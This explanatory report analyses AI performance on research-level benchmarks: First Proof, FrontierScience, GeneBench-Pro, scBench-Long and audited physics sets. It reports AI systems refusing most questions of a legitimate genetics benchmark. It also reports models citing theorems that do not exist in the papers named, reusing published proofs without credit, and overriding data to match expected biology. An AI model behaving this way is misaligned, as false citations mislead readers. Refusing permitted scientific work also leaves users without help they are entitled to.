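The first term smooths the string, and the noise disturbs it at every point and moment. The middle term, a Dirac delta, pushes the string upward with unlimited strength, but only where its height is exactly zero. The task is to prove or disprove that there is at most one invariant distribution, meaning a probability distribution over shapes of the string that the motion leaves unchanged.

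The statement is true. The three contributors needed four to five weeks to prove it, and they had judged the push too irregular for several classical methods.

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro claimed a complete proof, which went roughly as follows.

1. **There is an invariant distribution, μ.** The argument for this was correct, though the result was already known and the answer did not credit it.
2. **From every starting shape, the string's distribution averaged over later times is absolutely continuous with respect to μ.** This means that it gives no probability to any set of shapes to which μ gives none. The model cited a published result for this step.
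3. **Therefore μ is the only invariant distribution.** This conclusion depends on step 2.

The published result covers only almost every starting shape. The exceptions have probability zero under μ, but a second invariant distribution could be concentrated entirely on them, and the proof does not rule this out. This could not happen if step 2 held for every starting shape. A string that starts from an invariant distribution keeps that distribution, so the second distribution would also have to give probability zero to every set that has probability zero under μ.

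ChatGPT's answer called this property the "key point", but the misquoted result hid that it was unproved. All three referees rejected the proof, though Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would find the error hard to isolate.

ProofCouncil, using mainly the same model, proved the estimate it needed. It bounded the effect of the push with Khoa Lê's stochastic sewing lemma, which combines estimates over short time intervals into one for a longer period. It could then treat the push as a small disturbance of a simpler string without the push, whose invariant distribution is Gaussian and well understood. It used Girsanov's theorem, which compares the probabilities of random paths with and without a drift, to show that the string's distribution after a finite time is absolutely continuous with respect to the Gaussian one, and uniqueness followed.

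All three referees rated this proof essentially flawless. It established a somewhat stronger intermediate result than the contributors' own proof. However, it left some notation undefined and did not cite Lê's paper where it used the lemma. Running ProofCouncil on the problem cost $313, compared with $11 for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro.

### Missing ideas, unfinished details and false citations

No system solved Problems 4, 8 or 10 in June. In *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026), Johannes Schmitt, a member of the ProofCouncil team, explained that the systems lacked one critical and unexpected idea on some problems, and on others had the right approach but failed to work out all the details.

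ProofCouncil did not solve Problem 4, which concerns maps between four-dimensional boxes that do not enlarge areas, because it missed the most original step in the contributor's argument. It found part of that argument and made some progress beyond the existing literature. It reduced the problem to a complicated inequality but gave no reason to believe it, and acknowledged that the proof was incomplete. The attempt cost $951, more than any other in the batch.

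On Problem 10, about algebras of operators, ProofCouncil had a correct approach, but one referee estimated that an expert would need two days to a week to fix the write-up. On Problem 8, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro covered the easy material at length but gave the crucial step only one vague paragraph that appealed to standard arguments. Abouzaid and colleagues saw this imbalance repeatedly. Such proofs would score too high under a rubric that gave equal credit to every justified step, because most of their steps are routine.

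A false citation can conceal either kind of failure. For Problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to the one it had to prove and attributed it to a paper by Larry Guth, who contributed the problem. Guth's paper contains no such theorem. Gemini 2.5 Pro had done much the same at the 2025 olympiad. For Problem 3, both ChatGPT and the UCLA harness relied on two lemmas that do not appear in the sources they cited, and referees constructed a counterexample to the UCLA harness's version of one of them.

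An argument with a missing citation may still be complete. In June, referees passed several proofs for Problem 1 that did not cite important earlier papers.

The time people needed to solve a problem poorly predicted whether the systems could solve it. Problem 6 took its two contributors four to five months, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved it for $11. Guth solved Problem 4 in about two weeks, using a third of his working time, but no system came close to solving it. Williams suggested to Castelvecchi that the unsolved problems were further from existing literature, in subject or method, but not necessarily harder.

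### When correct proofs must also credit their sources

In October, referees found adequate citations in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions. Three of the ten were incorrect, so at least three correct proofs also had inadequate citations. First Proof did not break down the citation faults in its announcement, but according to the June reports, systems commonly reworked published arguments without credit and cited papers that did not support the claim.

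Problem 2 is the clearest example of the first fault. Richard Schwartz had recently published a proof about how short a paper Möbius band can be, and he contributed a variant that required a new argument or a careful adaptation of the old one. Three systems adapted the published proof. ProofCouncil followed his paper line by line in places and reused its labels without citing it. The UCLA harness cited older papers but not his, and one referee, evidently Schwartz himself, wrote that "it is pretty shocking that mine is not". ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited his paper only as background. All three passed, although Abouzaid and colleagues note that a journal would probably have rejected a human author's paper at once for what ProofCouncil did.

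Better access to sources or clearer instructions would probably not be enough to fix this. GPT-6 Astra had web search in October, and the June prompt for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro asked for a proof or a careful citation for every intermediate statement. One plausible explanation is that a model learns a technique from many texts in training without retaining where it came from. More checking seems to help, since ProofCouncil, which was built around GPT-6 Astra, cited sources adequately in seven of ten solutions.

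Counting attribution would lower the scores considerably. If any citation fault the June referees flagged meant failure, ProofCouncil would drop from six passes to two and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro from five to one. In October, seven of GPT-6 Astra's proofs were correct and four had adequate citations, so between one and four met both requirements. Nine of ProofCouncil's proofs were correct and seven had adequate citations, so six or seven met both.

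Such a rule would measure whether a proof is ready to publish rather than whether it proves the theorem. A mathematician who only needs to know that a lemma is true can use an uncredited proof and add the references later. Counting exposition would lower the scores further, since a third of ProofCouncil's October answers received negative average marks for it.

### How far ten problems can go

Because the solutions are unpublished, there is no suspicion that a system found or memorised the answer. That suspicion is hard to dismiss for the agents that searched the web on ACADREASON. Systems can still get help from related work, as Problem 2 shows. Expert referees can also accept a valid argument that is very different from the reference answer.

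Problem 3 asks for which probabilities p a certain inequality always holds, and nobody has a complete answer. The contributors proved it for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil proved it for values of the form 1/k, and for 2/k when k is at least 6, and found counterexamples for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. It missed a connection to a known conjecture, and the contributors considered that connection their main contribution. Referees passed the proof as correct and original, but it would have failed under a rubric drawn from the contributors' solution.

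Expert referees can still disagree about a proof. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turned the June reports into a test for automatic graders. It discarded all solutions from one error-filled system and every remaining solution on which the referees disagreed, which left 16 of the 39 proofs.

Scores from different batches are hard to compare. OpenAI's model rose from five problems to seven between June and October, but the problems, the permitted length of the human proofs and the marking rules had all changed. *From Solvers to Research* advises against pooling the two batches for this reason. Even within one batch, ProofCouncil led GPT-6 Astra by only two problems, nine to seven. A larger test would be slow and expensive to mark, and *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) says that First Proof's small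 scale and manual grading limit its usefulness.

Jiang and colleagues later reported that Ansatz, their harness, solved nine of the October problems with GPT-6 Astra and no web access. Its score is not equivalent to ProofCouncil's, because they gave it extra time on two problems and a language model checked its conclusions against the published answers without reviewing the proofs.

Each First Proof problem is also known to have a fairly short proof, while an open problem may not have one. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 problems posed by Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. The systems had to write machine-checked proofs in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems, and the other four solved none.

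## Scientific research tasks: FrontierScience and GeneBench-Pro

In June, First Proof needed thirty specialists to referee the answers to ten problems. Most benchmarks of scientific research avoid the need for expert referees by having a judge model grade each answer against a rubric, or by reducing the task to a few numbers or labels that a program can check. OpenAI has built a benchmark of each kind, FrontierScience and GeneBench-Pro respectively. A third benchmark, scBench-Long, applies both methods to the same attempts, so its results show how well partial credit predicts a correct conclusion.

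### Olympiad answers and research rubrics

OpenAI launched FrontierScience on December 16, 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Unleashes FrontierScience for AI-Fueled Scientific Reasoning*, and published a full paper in January 2026. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes two sets of questions. Former medallists and coaches from international science olympiads wrote the Olympiad set, which has 100 public questions with short answers, such as a formula or the name of a compound. Doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and professors wrote the Research set, which has 60 public questions, 20 each in physics, chemistry and biology. Each represents part of a research project and should take at least three to five hours.

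Each Research answer is scored out of ten on a rubric written for that question, and a score of at least seven counts as success. The judge, GPT-5, reads the answer and the rubric and returns the total. It is instructed to follow the rubric even where the rubric seems wrong.

More reasoning raised GPT-5.2's score from 67.5% to 77.1% on the Olympiad set and from 18% to 25% on the Research set. But o3 did slightly worse on the Research set at high effort than at medium effort. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76% on the Olympiad set, and the older GPT-5 matched GPT-5.2's 25% on the Research set.

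The two sets have different pass rules, so the gap between 77% and 25% does not directly measure how much harder research is than an olympiad. The question writers discarded or rewrote questions that OpenAI's internal models answered well, which lowers scores on both sets, probably most for OpenAI's models. Nobody has measured how human experts would score.

### A research rubric, item by item

One chemistry question is about a plastic that conducts electricity. Chemists first make a soluble precursor, then convert it into the final material with a weak base (triethylamine) and an oxidant such as iodine. The model must explain why this route works, how the conversion happens and what gives the material its electronic properties. The table shows a hypothetical answer graded with a shortened version of the published rubric.

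| Requirement (one point each) | Hypothetical answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Three advantages of making a soluble precursor first | Gives all three | 1 |
| Why the reaction needs a molybdenum catalyst | Explains that it is more reactive than the ruthenium alternative | 1 |
| The base and the oxidant form a charge-transfer complex, which lets a weak base start the reaction | Says that the base simply removes a proton | 0 |
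| How that complex activates the precursor | Omits it | 0 |
| The overall oxidation, its driving force and the role of the oxidant | Explains all of them | 1 |
| Why the chain is flat: flat building blocks and no crowding between them | Mentions only the flat building blocks | 0 |
| Why flatness helps charge move both along and between chains | Explains both | 1 |
| Why the material accepts electrons easily: its carbonyl groups (half a point), acting through two named effects (half a point) | Identifies the groups but only one effect | 0.5 |
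| Two benefits of accepting electrons easily | Gives both | 1 |
| How the design reconciles competing demands on such materials | Explains it | 1 |

The answer earns 6.5 points and fails. It would have reached seven and passed if it had named the second electronic effect, even without a correct explanation of how the reaction starts. The pass rule is therefore more lenient than those for ACADREASON and the business cases.

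The two zeros for the reaction mechanism also have the same cause. The guidelines require rubric items to be independent, but both of these items depend on the charge-transfer complex, so a chemist who defended a different mechanism would lose two points for one disagreement.

Wang and colleagues also print a sample response to a question about phthalocyanines, ring-shaped molecules used as dyes. The question asks how changes to certain nitrogen atoms affect the ring's electrons and properties. Several rubric items require the answer to describe how rings with 16 and 17 shared electrons behave, but the question mentions neither number, so a model has to know or guess which molecules the question writer had in mind. The response begins with the usual 18-electron ring and suggests that changes might produce 20 or 22. It would probably earn the point for explaining why traditional synthesis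 gives chemists little control, but this general discussion can't meet the items about the 16- and 17-electron rings.

Wang and colleagues identify four common problems in the models' answers: errors of reasoning or logic, poor understanding of niche concepts, miscalculations and factual mistakes. They don't report how often each occurs, so it's unclear whether a typical failure comes from missing knowledge or bad reasoning. They also don't report average points, which would show how close the failed answers came to seven.

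Later scores on the Research set are higher. Wizwand's *Scientific research reasoning on FrontierScience Research*, a May 2026 compilation, lists ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Pro at 33.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 23.3%. LLM Stats' *FrontierScience Research* lists Meta's Muse Spark at 38.3%. These scores come from different teams, which may have used different tools and judges.

The software around a model can make a larger difference than the choice of model. In April 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 53.3% in an agent system called EvoMaster and 18.3% in another called OpenClaw, according to Wizwand's *Scientific Research on FrontierScience Research track*. Those scores correspond to 32 and 11 passes on 60 questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a newer model, lists several science benchmarks but not FrontierScience, so the scores from spring 2026 are the latest available.

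### GeneBench-Pro: every number must be right

FrontierScience questions contain everything a model needs to answer them, whereas in GeneBench-Pro the model receives data files of uncertain quality and has to decide how to analyse them. *GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026) describes 129 problems in genetics and related fields, released on June 30. The model can write and run code but has no internet access. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026), estimates that a typical problem would take a human expert 20 to 40 hours.

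One problem is about screening for a genetic disease that a child can inherit only if both parents carry a harmful variant of the gene DRX1. The agent must estimate five probabilities, including the chance that a person of African ancestry carries a variant despite a negative test. To do this, it has to discard signals that only resemble a deletion in the gene, estimate how often the test detects each type of variant in each ancestry group, and then average over all potential partners, not only those who took the test.

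The correct chance of being a carrier after a negative test is 0.0396. If both parents are carriers, the child has a one in four chance of inheriting the disease, so the couple's risk is

0.0396 × (share of potential partners who are carriers) × ¼ = 0.00277.

This implies that about 28% of potential partners are carriers. The test detects deletions less well in people of African ancestry, so an agent that uses one detection rate for everyone will underestimate the first probability and therefore the couple's risk. It scores zero even if its other three numbers are right, because the grading program requires every number to fall within a set tolerance. Li and Ho argue that an agent that returns the wrong answer has not automated the analysis, however many steps it got right.

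With real data, experts can often defend several methods that give different answers. Li and Ho therefore simulated all the data and checked that plausible mistakes would lead to clearly different numbers. The prompts falsely tell the agent that the data came from a real experiment and that the quality of its reasoning will count. The program ignores the written explanation.

| Model, June 2026 | Pass rate | Problems never solved | Problems solved in at least half of attempts | Pass rate on 50 problems for outside testing |
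|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 31.5% | 55.8% | 30.2% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.7% | 45.7% | 30.2% | 16.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.0% | 67.4% | 14.0% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.0% | 64.3% | 8.5% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8.1% | 70.5% | 5.4% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.9% | 77.5% | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.6% | 96.1% | 0% | 0% |

Whether a problem counts as "never solved" depends on the number of attempts. Sol Pro has a higher pass rate than Sol but more unsolved problems, at least partly because it had five attempts at each problem and Sol had ten. Li and Ho report MiniMax M2.7's score on the 50 outside-testing problems as 0.0 ± 0.0%, but their resampling method, like the standard error bar, always gives a margin of zero when every attempt fails.

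A typical problem requires six decisions, each of which could change the answer. If those decisions were independent and equally hard, a model would have to get each one right 70% of the time to match GPT-5.5's pass rate of 12.0%, and 81% of the time to match Sol's 28.7%. This is only a rough illustration because success varied so much between problems. Li and Ho do not report pass rates by number of decisions.

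Some early failures could have been caused by errors in the benchmark. Outside experts reviewed 84 problems, and in response Li and Ho withdrew two and corrected others, including one whose reference solution implemented a standard method incorrectly. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on the 47 problems in the final set that no outside expert reviewed (34.1%) than on the reviewed ones (25.7%), so errors in the unreviewed problems are unlikely to be the main reason for its low overall score.

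OpenAI later reported 37.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 32.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not explain why Sol's score rose from 28.7%, though the increase is within the June margin of error. In June, OpenAI had suggested that models might saturate the benchmark by the end of the year, but GPT-6 Astra still failed most attempts.

All these scores come from OpenAI's own tests. Li and Ho gave 50 of the harder problems to Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, but it does not appear to have published any results. Its scores would not be comparable with 28.7%, because Sol scored 16.3% on those problems. OpenAI left Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 out of its later comparison because they refused most of the questions, so their ability on these tasks is unknown.

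### Noticing a problem without acting on it

Li and Ho's main diagnosis is that models often detect a problem in the data but do not change the analysis to account for it. A model may treat an anomaly as a few rows to clean up when it requires a different statistical method.

One of the ten public problems shows how costly this can be. It concerns a hypothetical cancer drug that targets a gene called TXR1. The drug should help when a structural variant, a large rearrangement of DNA, has activated the gene. OpenAI's published explanation of the problem requires the agent to identify those tumours first, from DNA sequences and other evidence, and only then to assess the drug. OpenAI's prompt defines the drug's net value as

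net value = (percentage-point gain in patients who benefit) − 0.35 × (percentage of patients with serious toxicity).

The agent must recommend the drug if this value is positive.

An agent can describe the data correctly and still reach the wrong decision, as an invented example shows. A drug helps an additional 12% of patients whose tumours have the right rearrangement, helps nobody else, and causes serious toxicity in 20% of both groups. For the right patients, its net value is 12 − 0.35 × 20 = 5, so the agent should recommend it. But half the tumours in the agent's analysis lack the rearrangement, and the agent records this in its notes without excluding them. The average benefit falls to 6 points and the net value to −1, so the agent recommends against a drug that would help the intended patients.

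An earlier version of the prompt did not make clear that the rearrangement had to cause the activation. A reviewer pointed out that an agent could reasonably count tumours with many extra copies of the gene, and Li and Ho added the missing words. Before that correction, an agent could have failed despite noticing the relevant evidence and acting on it sensibly.

Li and Ho support their diagnosis with excerpts from the explanations that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave on three other problems. In one problem, the models had to estimate how a genetic variant affects the amount of a protein, using measurements of six fragments of the protein. Both models excluded four faulty calibration runs and corrected for differences between laboratory plates. GPT-5.5 then averaged all six fragments. Sol found that two fragments responded differently to the variant and correctly averaged only the other four.

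This is weak evidence that GPT-5.5 noticed the problem without acting on it. Its explanation mentions the faulty calibration runs, which it handled properly, but not the two inconsistent fragments, which it may never have examined. In another example, about a treatment that patients started at different times, GPT-5.5 accounted for the timing but not for how a patient's changing health can influence both treatment and outcome. Nothing in the excerpt shows that it recognised the second problem. In both cases, the model may simply have fixed one problem and missed another.

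The excerpts are also brief summaries that the models wrote with their answers. Li and Ho selected the runs and do not count how often each kind of failure occurred. Lex Flagel, one of the outside reviewers, told OpenAI that most agents seemed to fail on discrepancies in the data and "aren't cautious enough about data issues". This could equally mean that the agents did not look for problems or that they did not act on the ones they found.

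A better test would record separately whether the model stated the problem, changed the analysis and got the final answer right. GeneBench-Pro scores only the final answer. Li and Ho say future versions may also score intermediate stages. Those scores could provide the missing evidence if they separate detecting a problem from responding to it.

### What rubric scores predicted on scBench-Long

*scBench-Long* (Diks, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scores both the agent's work and its conclusion. Its 21 tasks use data from five published studies of individual cells, on subjects such as melanoma and lethal COVID-19. The agent receives raw or nearly raw data and must state a biological conclusion in a fixed set of terms that a program can check. Judge models separately read the record of the agent's work and give credit for key steps, such as choosing the right comparison or keeping data from different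 donors apart.

Diks and colleagues collected 1,068 completed runs across 17 combinations of model and harness. Of these, 1,066 earned some rubric credit, but only 125 (11.7%) reached the correct conclusion. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, passed 16 of 63 runs (25.4%). Five tasks had no passing runs.

Passing runs had an average rubric score of 75.9%, compared with 58.7% for failing runs, so the average failing run earned more than three quarters as much credit as the average passing run. A randomly chosen passing run would have a higher rubric score than a randomly chosen failing run 77% of the time. Chance would give 50%, so partial credit contains information about success.

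The rubric score is much less reliable for deciding whether a particular run succeeded. Of the 106 runs in the top tenth by rubric score, 47 (44%) passed. That is almost four times the overall pass rate, but most of these runs still reached the wrong conclusion. More than 60% of the successful runs scored below the top tenth.

The correlation between rubric score and passing was only 0.29, partly because passes were rare. If half the runs had passed, with the same averages and spread of scores, it would have been about 0.43. Disagreement between the judges was not the main cause of the weak correlation either, since their scores had an average correlation of 0.90 with one another. They agreed on how much of the listed work an agent had done, but that work did not determine whether the conclusion was right.

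Some of the 17-point gap may also come from differences in difficulty between the 21 tasks, whose pass rates ranged from zero to 51%. Agents would tend to earn more rubric credit and pass more often on easier tasks, even if credit and passing were unrelated within each task. Diks and colleagues report the relationship for all tasks together, so the gap may overstate how well partial credit separates good and bad attempts at the same task.

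Agents could make real progress on one melanoma task by recognising the relevant cell states, but no run passed. The task compares tumour cells found attached to immune cells with tumour cells found alone. Agents often identified plausible differences between the two groups, but then made causal claims that the data could not support. A difference might have existed before the cells met or developed because they met, and some of the signal could have come from the attached immune cell's genetic material.

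Another melanoma task provides more direct evidence on whether agents follow what they find. Diks and colleagues swapped the labels for single cells and attached cells but left the measurements unchanged, so an agent could discover the error by examining the data. Many models instead changed their result back to fit the expected biology, or followed the data partway and then drew too broad a conclusion. At least some of the models that changed their result must have obtained the unexpected one first and then overridden it. That is closer to Li and Ho's diagnosis than GPT-5.5's failure to mention two inconsistent fragments is.

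Passing runs also missed about a quarter of the rubric credit, perhaps because they reached the conclusion by a route the rubric did not cover or despite mistakes. A rubric score of 76% therefore does not mean that an agent is 76% of the way to a correct answer. The steps it missed may be unnecessary, or a single missing inference may make the answer wrong.

An increase in partial credit is therefore limited evidence of progress. Suppose a new model prepares data and identifies cell types better than its predecessor but makes the same unsupported causal claims. Its rubric score will rise, but its pass rate on tasks like the melanoma comparison will stay at zero. The higher score helps developers see which parts of the work have improved, especially when every model's pass rate is zero, but it is poor evidence that correct conclusions will follow soon.

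FrontierScience cannot check its own rubrics this way, because it defines success as earning seven points on them. If a rubric omits the decisive inference or gives it only one point, an answer can pass without it. A separate test of the final conclusion, like the one in scBench-Long, would show whether answers that earn seven points usually get the science right.

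## Physics benchmarks re-marked by physicists

Many physics benchmarks grade only the final answer, so every score depends on the reference answer and on the grader that compares the model's answer with it. Most 2025 models scored close to zero on CritPt, a set of research-level problems. In September 2026 a team led from Yale reported that physicists had re-marked CritPt and five other benchmarks, and that most of the failures they examined involved faulty questions, reference answers or graders.

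### CritPt's near-zero scores of 2025

Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*, collected 71 problems from more than 50 physicists, who based them on their own research. The problems took an average of more than 40 hours of expert work each. The physicists compare them in difficulty to a warm-up exercise that a supervisor might give a new doctoral student. One problem is public. The answers to the other 70 are private, and a server marks a full set of responses without revealing which ones were right.

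The public problem is about detecting errors in a quantum computer. A circuit prepares a state of four qubits, and each two-qubit gate in it fails with probability p. The model must find how closely the final state matches the intended one, after the experimenter has discarded every run with a detectable error. The answer is 1 minus a ratio of two polynomials in p. For small p this is about 1 − 0.64p², but a model that finds this term and gets any other coefficient wrong scores zero. GPT-5 failed all five attempts without tools and succeeded in four of five when it could run code.

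Grading scripts compare numbers within a tolerance, check formulas for algebraic equivalence, and run test cases on answers that are Python functions. If a problem requires several quantities, all must match.

GPT-5 averaged 5.7% over five attempts at each of the 70 private problems, and 12.6% with code and web search. No other model scored above 2.0%. Claude Opus 4 scored 0.3% and GPT-4o scored zero. When Zhu and colleagues counted only problems that a model solved in at least four of five attempts, GPT-5 without tools solved three and no other model solved any.

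Scores then rose but stayed low. Hugging Face's *physics-intern* (2026) reports that the best score in May 2026 was GPT-5.5 Pro's 30.6%. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads the leaderboard on Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* with 35.7%.

### Three reasons for a rejected answer

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues doubted these scores because physicists who used the models in their own work reported much stronger performance. They tested GPT-5.6 Sol and other models on text-only questions from six benchmarks and recruited faculty members and graduate researchers to find out why answers had failed.

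Three of the benchmarks draw on existing exercises and exams. UGPhysics covers undergraduate physics, PHYBench extends to olympiad problems, and PRISM-Physics has advanced textbook-style problems. Experts wrote new questions for the other three, HLE-Physics, CMT-Benchmark and CritPt. HLE-Physics is the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many subjects. CMT-Benchmark covers condensed matter theory, the study of how large numbers of particles behave in solids and liquids.

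The auditors gave each case one of three labels.

- **Model error:** the question and the reference answer are sound, and the model's answer is wrong.
- **Grader error:** the question and the reference answer are sound and the model's answer is correct, but the grader rejected it.
- **Benchmark error:** the question is ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete, or its reference answer is wrong.

Stanford AI Lab uses a similar division, with separate categories for ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys. Its example of a grading fault is a program that rejects "$4.00" because the key contains only "4".

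On the three benchmarks drawn from existing material, the auditors attributed 148 of 152 failures to the benchmark or the grader and four to the model. In 91 of the 148, the grader was wrong and the auditors confirmed that the model's answer was correct. The other 57 were benchmark errors, meaning that the question was faulty, whether or not the model's physics was sound. On HLE-Physics, 86 of 98 failures were benchmark errors, four were grader errors and eight were model errors. Ansari and colleagues report that the model often answered correctly where the reference answer was wrong, but they give no count.

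### A correct rope tension that scored zero

In one PHYBench problem, three identical balls sit on a smooth table, touching each other, with a rope around them at the height of their centres. A fourth ball rests on top, and each ball weighs P. The task is to find the tension T in the rope.

The four centres form a regular tetrahedron. A line from the top centre to a lower one makes an angle θ with the vertical, where cos θ = √(2/3) and sin θ = 1/√3. If N is the force between the top ball and each lower one, the three upward components must support the top ball, so 3N cos θ = P and N = P/√6. This force pushes each lower ball outward with N sin θ = P/(3√2). The rope pulls the ball inward with 2T cos 30° = √3 T. Setting the two equal gives

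T = P/(3√6).

GPT-5.6 Sol gave this answer. The reference answer is √6P/18, and multiplying the top and bottom of the model's fraction by √6 shows that they are equal:

P/(3√6) = √6P/(3 × 6) = √6P/18.

PHYBench's grader scores the distance between the model's written expression and the reference expression, with 100 for a match, and it gave this answer zero. The partial-credit score was wrong along with the strict one because both came from the same faulty comparison.

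Grader errors account for 88 of the 130 failures the auditors examined on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics. Both benchmarks use fixed rules instead of a judge model to grade answers. In one case, a PRISM-Physics grader rejected a four-part answer about a diver, though every part matched the reference. The most visible difference was that the model wrote (bV₀/m)t where the reference had bV₀t/m.

Faulty graders can also distort comparisons between models. On PHYBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro originally scored 46.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol 26.5%. After correction, they scored 89.9% and 90.2%, so Gemini's 20-point lead came from faulty grading rather than better physics.

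### Questions without a single right answer

CritPt's challenge 44 uses the Kitaev honeycomb model, which describes spins on a honeycomb lattice that interact differently along each of three directions. The answer must include the number of lowest-energy states on a small lattice, how many of them belong to a certain class, and their energy to three decimal places. The problem statement sets every interaction strength to 1 but does not give the formula for the energy.

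Physicists write that formula either with Pauli matrices, σ, or with spin operators, S = σ/2. Each term multiplies two of them, and (σ/2)(σ/2) = σσ/4, so the energies differ by a factor of four between conventions, while both counts of states stay the same. A model that used a different convention from the question's author could get both counts right, calculate the energy correctly in its own convention and still score zero. A human marker would accept an answer that explained its convention, but CritPt's script checks only the final values.

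The auditor fixed the question by adding the full formula with Pauli matrices. CritPt's reviewers had missed the omission, although Zhu and colleagues had put each problem through several rounds of revision and specialist review.

Wrong reference answers are sometimes easier to spot. In one HLE-Physics question about the angles between four stars as two observers see them, the quantity to find is (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄). The reference answer was −√2, which is impossible because 1 − cos θ is never negative. GPT-5.6 Sol's answer, 2 − √2, was correct, and the auditor traced the error to the last line of arithmetic in the reference solution.

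### How dropping questions raised the scores

After the audit, Ansari and colleagues reran the models and graded every answer with a judge model. They dropped the faulty questions they had found on four benchmarks and repaired most of those on CMT-Benchmark and CritPt. The table gives GPT-5.6 Sol's average scores before and after. The last column, calculated from the published scores, gives the average number of questions the model answered correctly per pass through the set.

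| Benchmark | Questions | Score | Correct answers per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5% → 90.2% | 26.5 → 78.5 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0% → 94.6% | 13.0 → 70.0 |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0% → 92.1% | 83.0 → 75.5 |
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3% → 78.7% | 95.5 → 91.3 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0% → 87.2% | 30.5 → 42.8 |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3% → 87.5% | 22.6 → 47.3 |

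On HLE-Physics and UGPhysics, the number of correct answers fell slightly, and the scores rose only because questions were dropped. That is legitimate if the dropped questions were really faulty, but the 31-point rise on HLE-Physics depends entirely on the auditors' verdicts on 86 questions. On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, by contrast, the new grader recognised many more of the model's answers as correct.

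The auditors' choice of questions also favoured GPT-5.6 Sol on four of the benchmarks, because they reviewed only questions that it had failed in an earlier run. In that run it had up to five attempts at each question on HLE-Physics and PHYBench, and one on PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics. Of the 116 HLE-Physics questions that remained after the audit, 104 (90%) were ones that it had passed and nobody had reviewed. It had also passed all 74 remaining PRISM-Physics questions or, in the auditors' judgement, answered them correctly. Its corrected scores on these benchmarks therefore mainly measure how reliably it repeats an earlier success.

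Some of the unreviewed passes could also be undeserved, since HLE-Physics includes multiple-choice questions. With four options and five attempts, a model guessing at random would pass 76% of the time.

In the audit run, GPT-5.6 Sol gave at least one acceptable answer to 108 of the 116 remaining HLE-Physics questions, or 93%. If half of the 104 unreviewed questions were faulty, and the model had been marked correct on all of those, dropping them as well would leave 56 correct out of 64, or 88%. If ten of the accepted answers were wrong, the rate would be 98 out of 116, or 84%. Both rates would still be far above the original 47.3%.

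The comparison is cleaner for CMT-Benchmark because experts reviewed all 50 questions, whether or not the model had passed them. They found faults in 30, repaired 29 and dropped one. The same grader marked the answers before and after these changes, so GPT-5.6 Sol's gain of 26 points came from the changes to the questions and reference answers, apart from ordinary variation between runs.

### Where CritPt's 55 points came from

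CritPt scores rose the most among the three expert-written benchmarks, but this rise is the hardest to interpret because several things changed at once. Artificial Analysis obtained the original 32.3% without giving the model agent software, and it used the private reference answers. Ansari and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol coding tools and web search, reviewed only 56 of the 70 problems because they lacked specialists for the rest, and had each reviewer derive a new reference answer.

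Repairs to the wording explain little of the difference. The model scored 82.6% under the new procedure on the 56 problems as originally worded. The auditors later found 21 of these problems faulty, repaired 19 and dropped two, which raised the score to 87.5%.

The choice of problems explains little either. The original score amounts to 22.6 correct answers out of 70. Even if all of them were among the 56 reviewed problems, the original score on the 56 would have been only 40%. A model that solved 82.6% of the 56 and none of the other 14 would still score 66% on the full set.

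Tools could explain more of the increase, since code and web search had doubled GPT-5's score in 2025. But Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 17.7% to 54.6% without tools in the audit. Even if all its original successes had been on the 54 problems in the corrected set, its starting score on those problems would have been 23%. That leaves more than 30 points to be explained by the new reference answers, the new grader and the repairs. Ansari and colleagues suspect that CritPt's grader rejected many correct answers, as PHYBench's did, but they could not confirm this because the server does not report verdicts on individual problems.

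The new reference answers could also be wrong. Only one specialist handled each problem, and reviewers could use AI tools as long as they verified the results themselves. A reviewer who relied on a language model might reproduce an error that GPT-5.6 Sol also makes.

A separate audit makes this less likely to explain the whole rise. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a version of CritPt in which Anthropic's experts corrected 31 of the 71 problem statements (44%). The Yale-led team found faults in 38% of the problems it reviewed. Ansari and colleagues report that Fable 5.1 averaged 88.4% on the corrected version. However, Anthropic was testing its own model and used another of its models as the judge.

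### Disagreements between auditors, and CritPt v2

On the four benchmarks where auditors were shown only failures, physics doctoral students made the judgements with an AI-generated review in front of them. Two students independently labelled 196 of the 250 failures and agreed on 71% of them. A third student settled the disagreements.

The two students agreed more often than that figure suggests on whether the model had made an error. In 34 of their 56 disagreements, one student saw a benchmark error and the other a grader error, so neither attributed the failure to the model. They disagreed about whether the model was at fault in only 22 cases, or 11%. The final count was 12 model errors, and it would have been at most 34 of 250 if all 22 had been ruled model errors. But both students saw an AI-generated review, which may have partly influenced their agreement.

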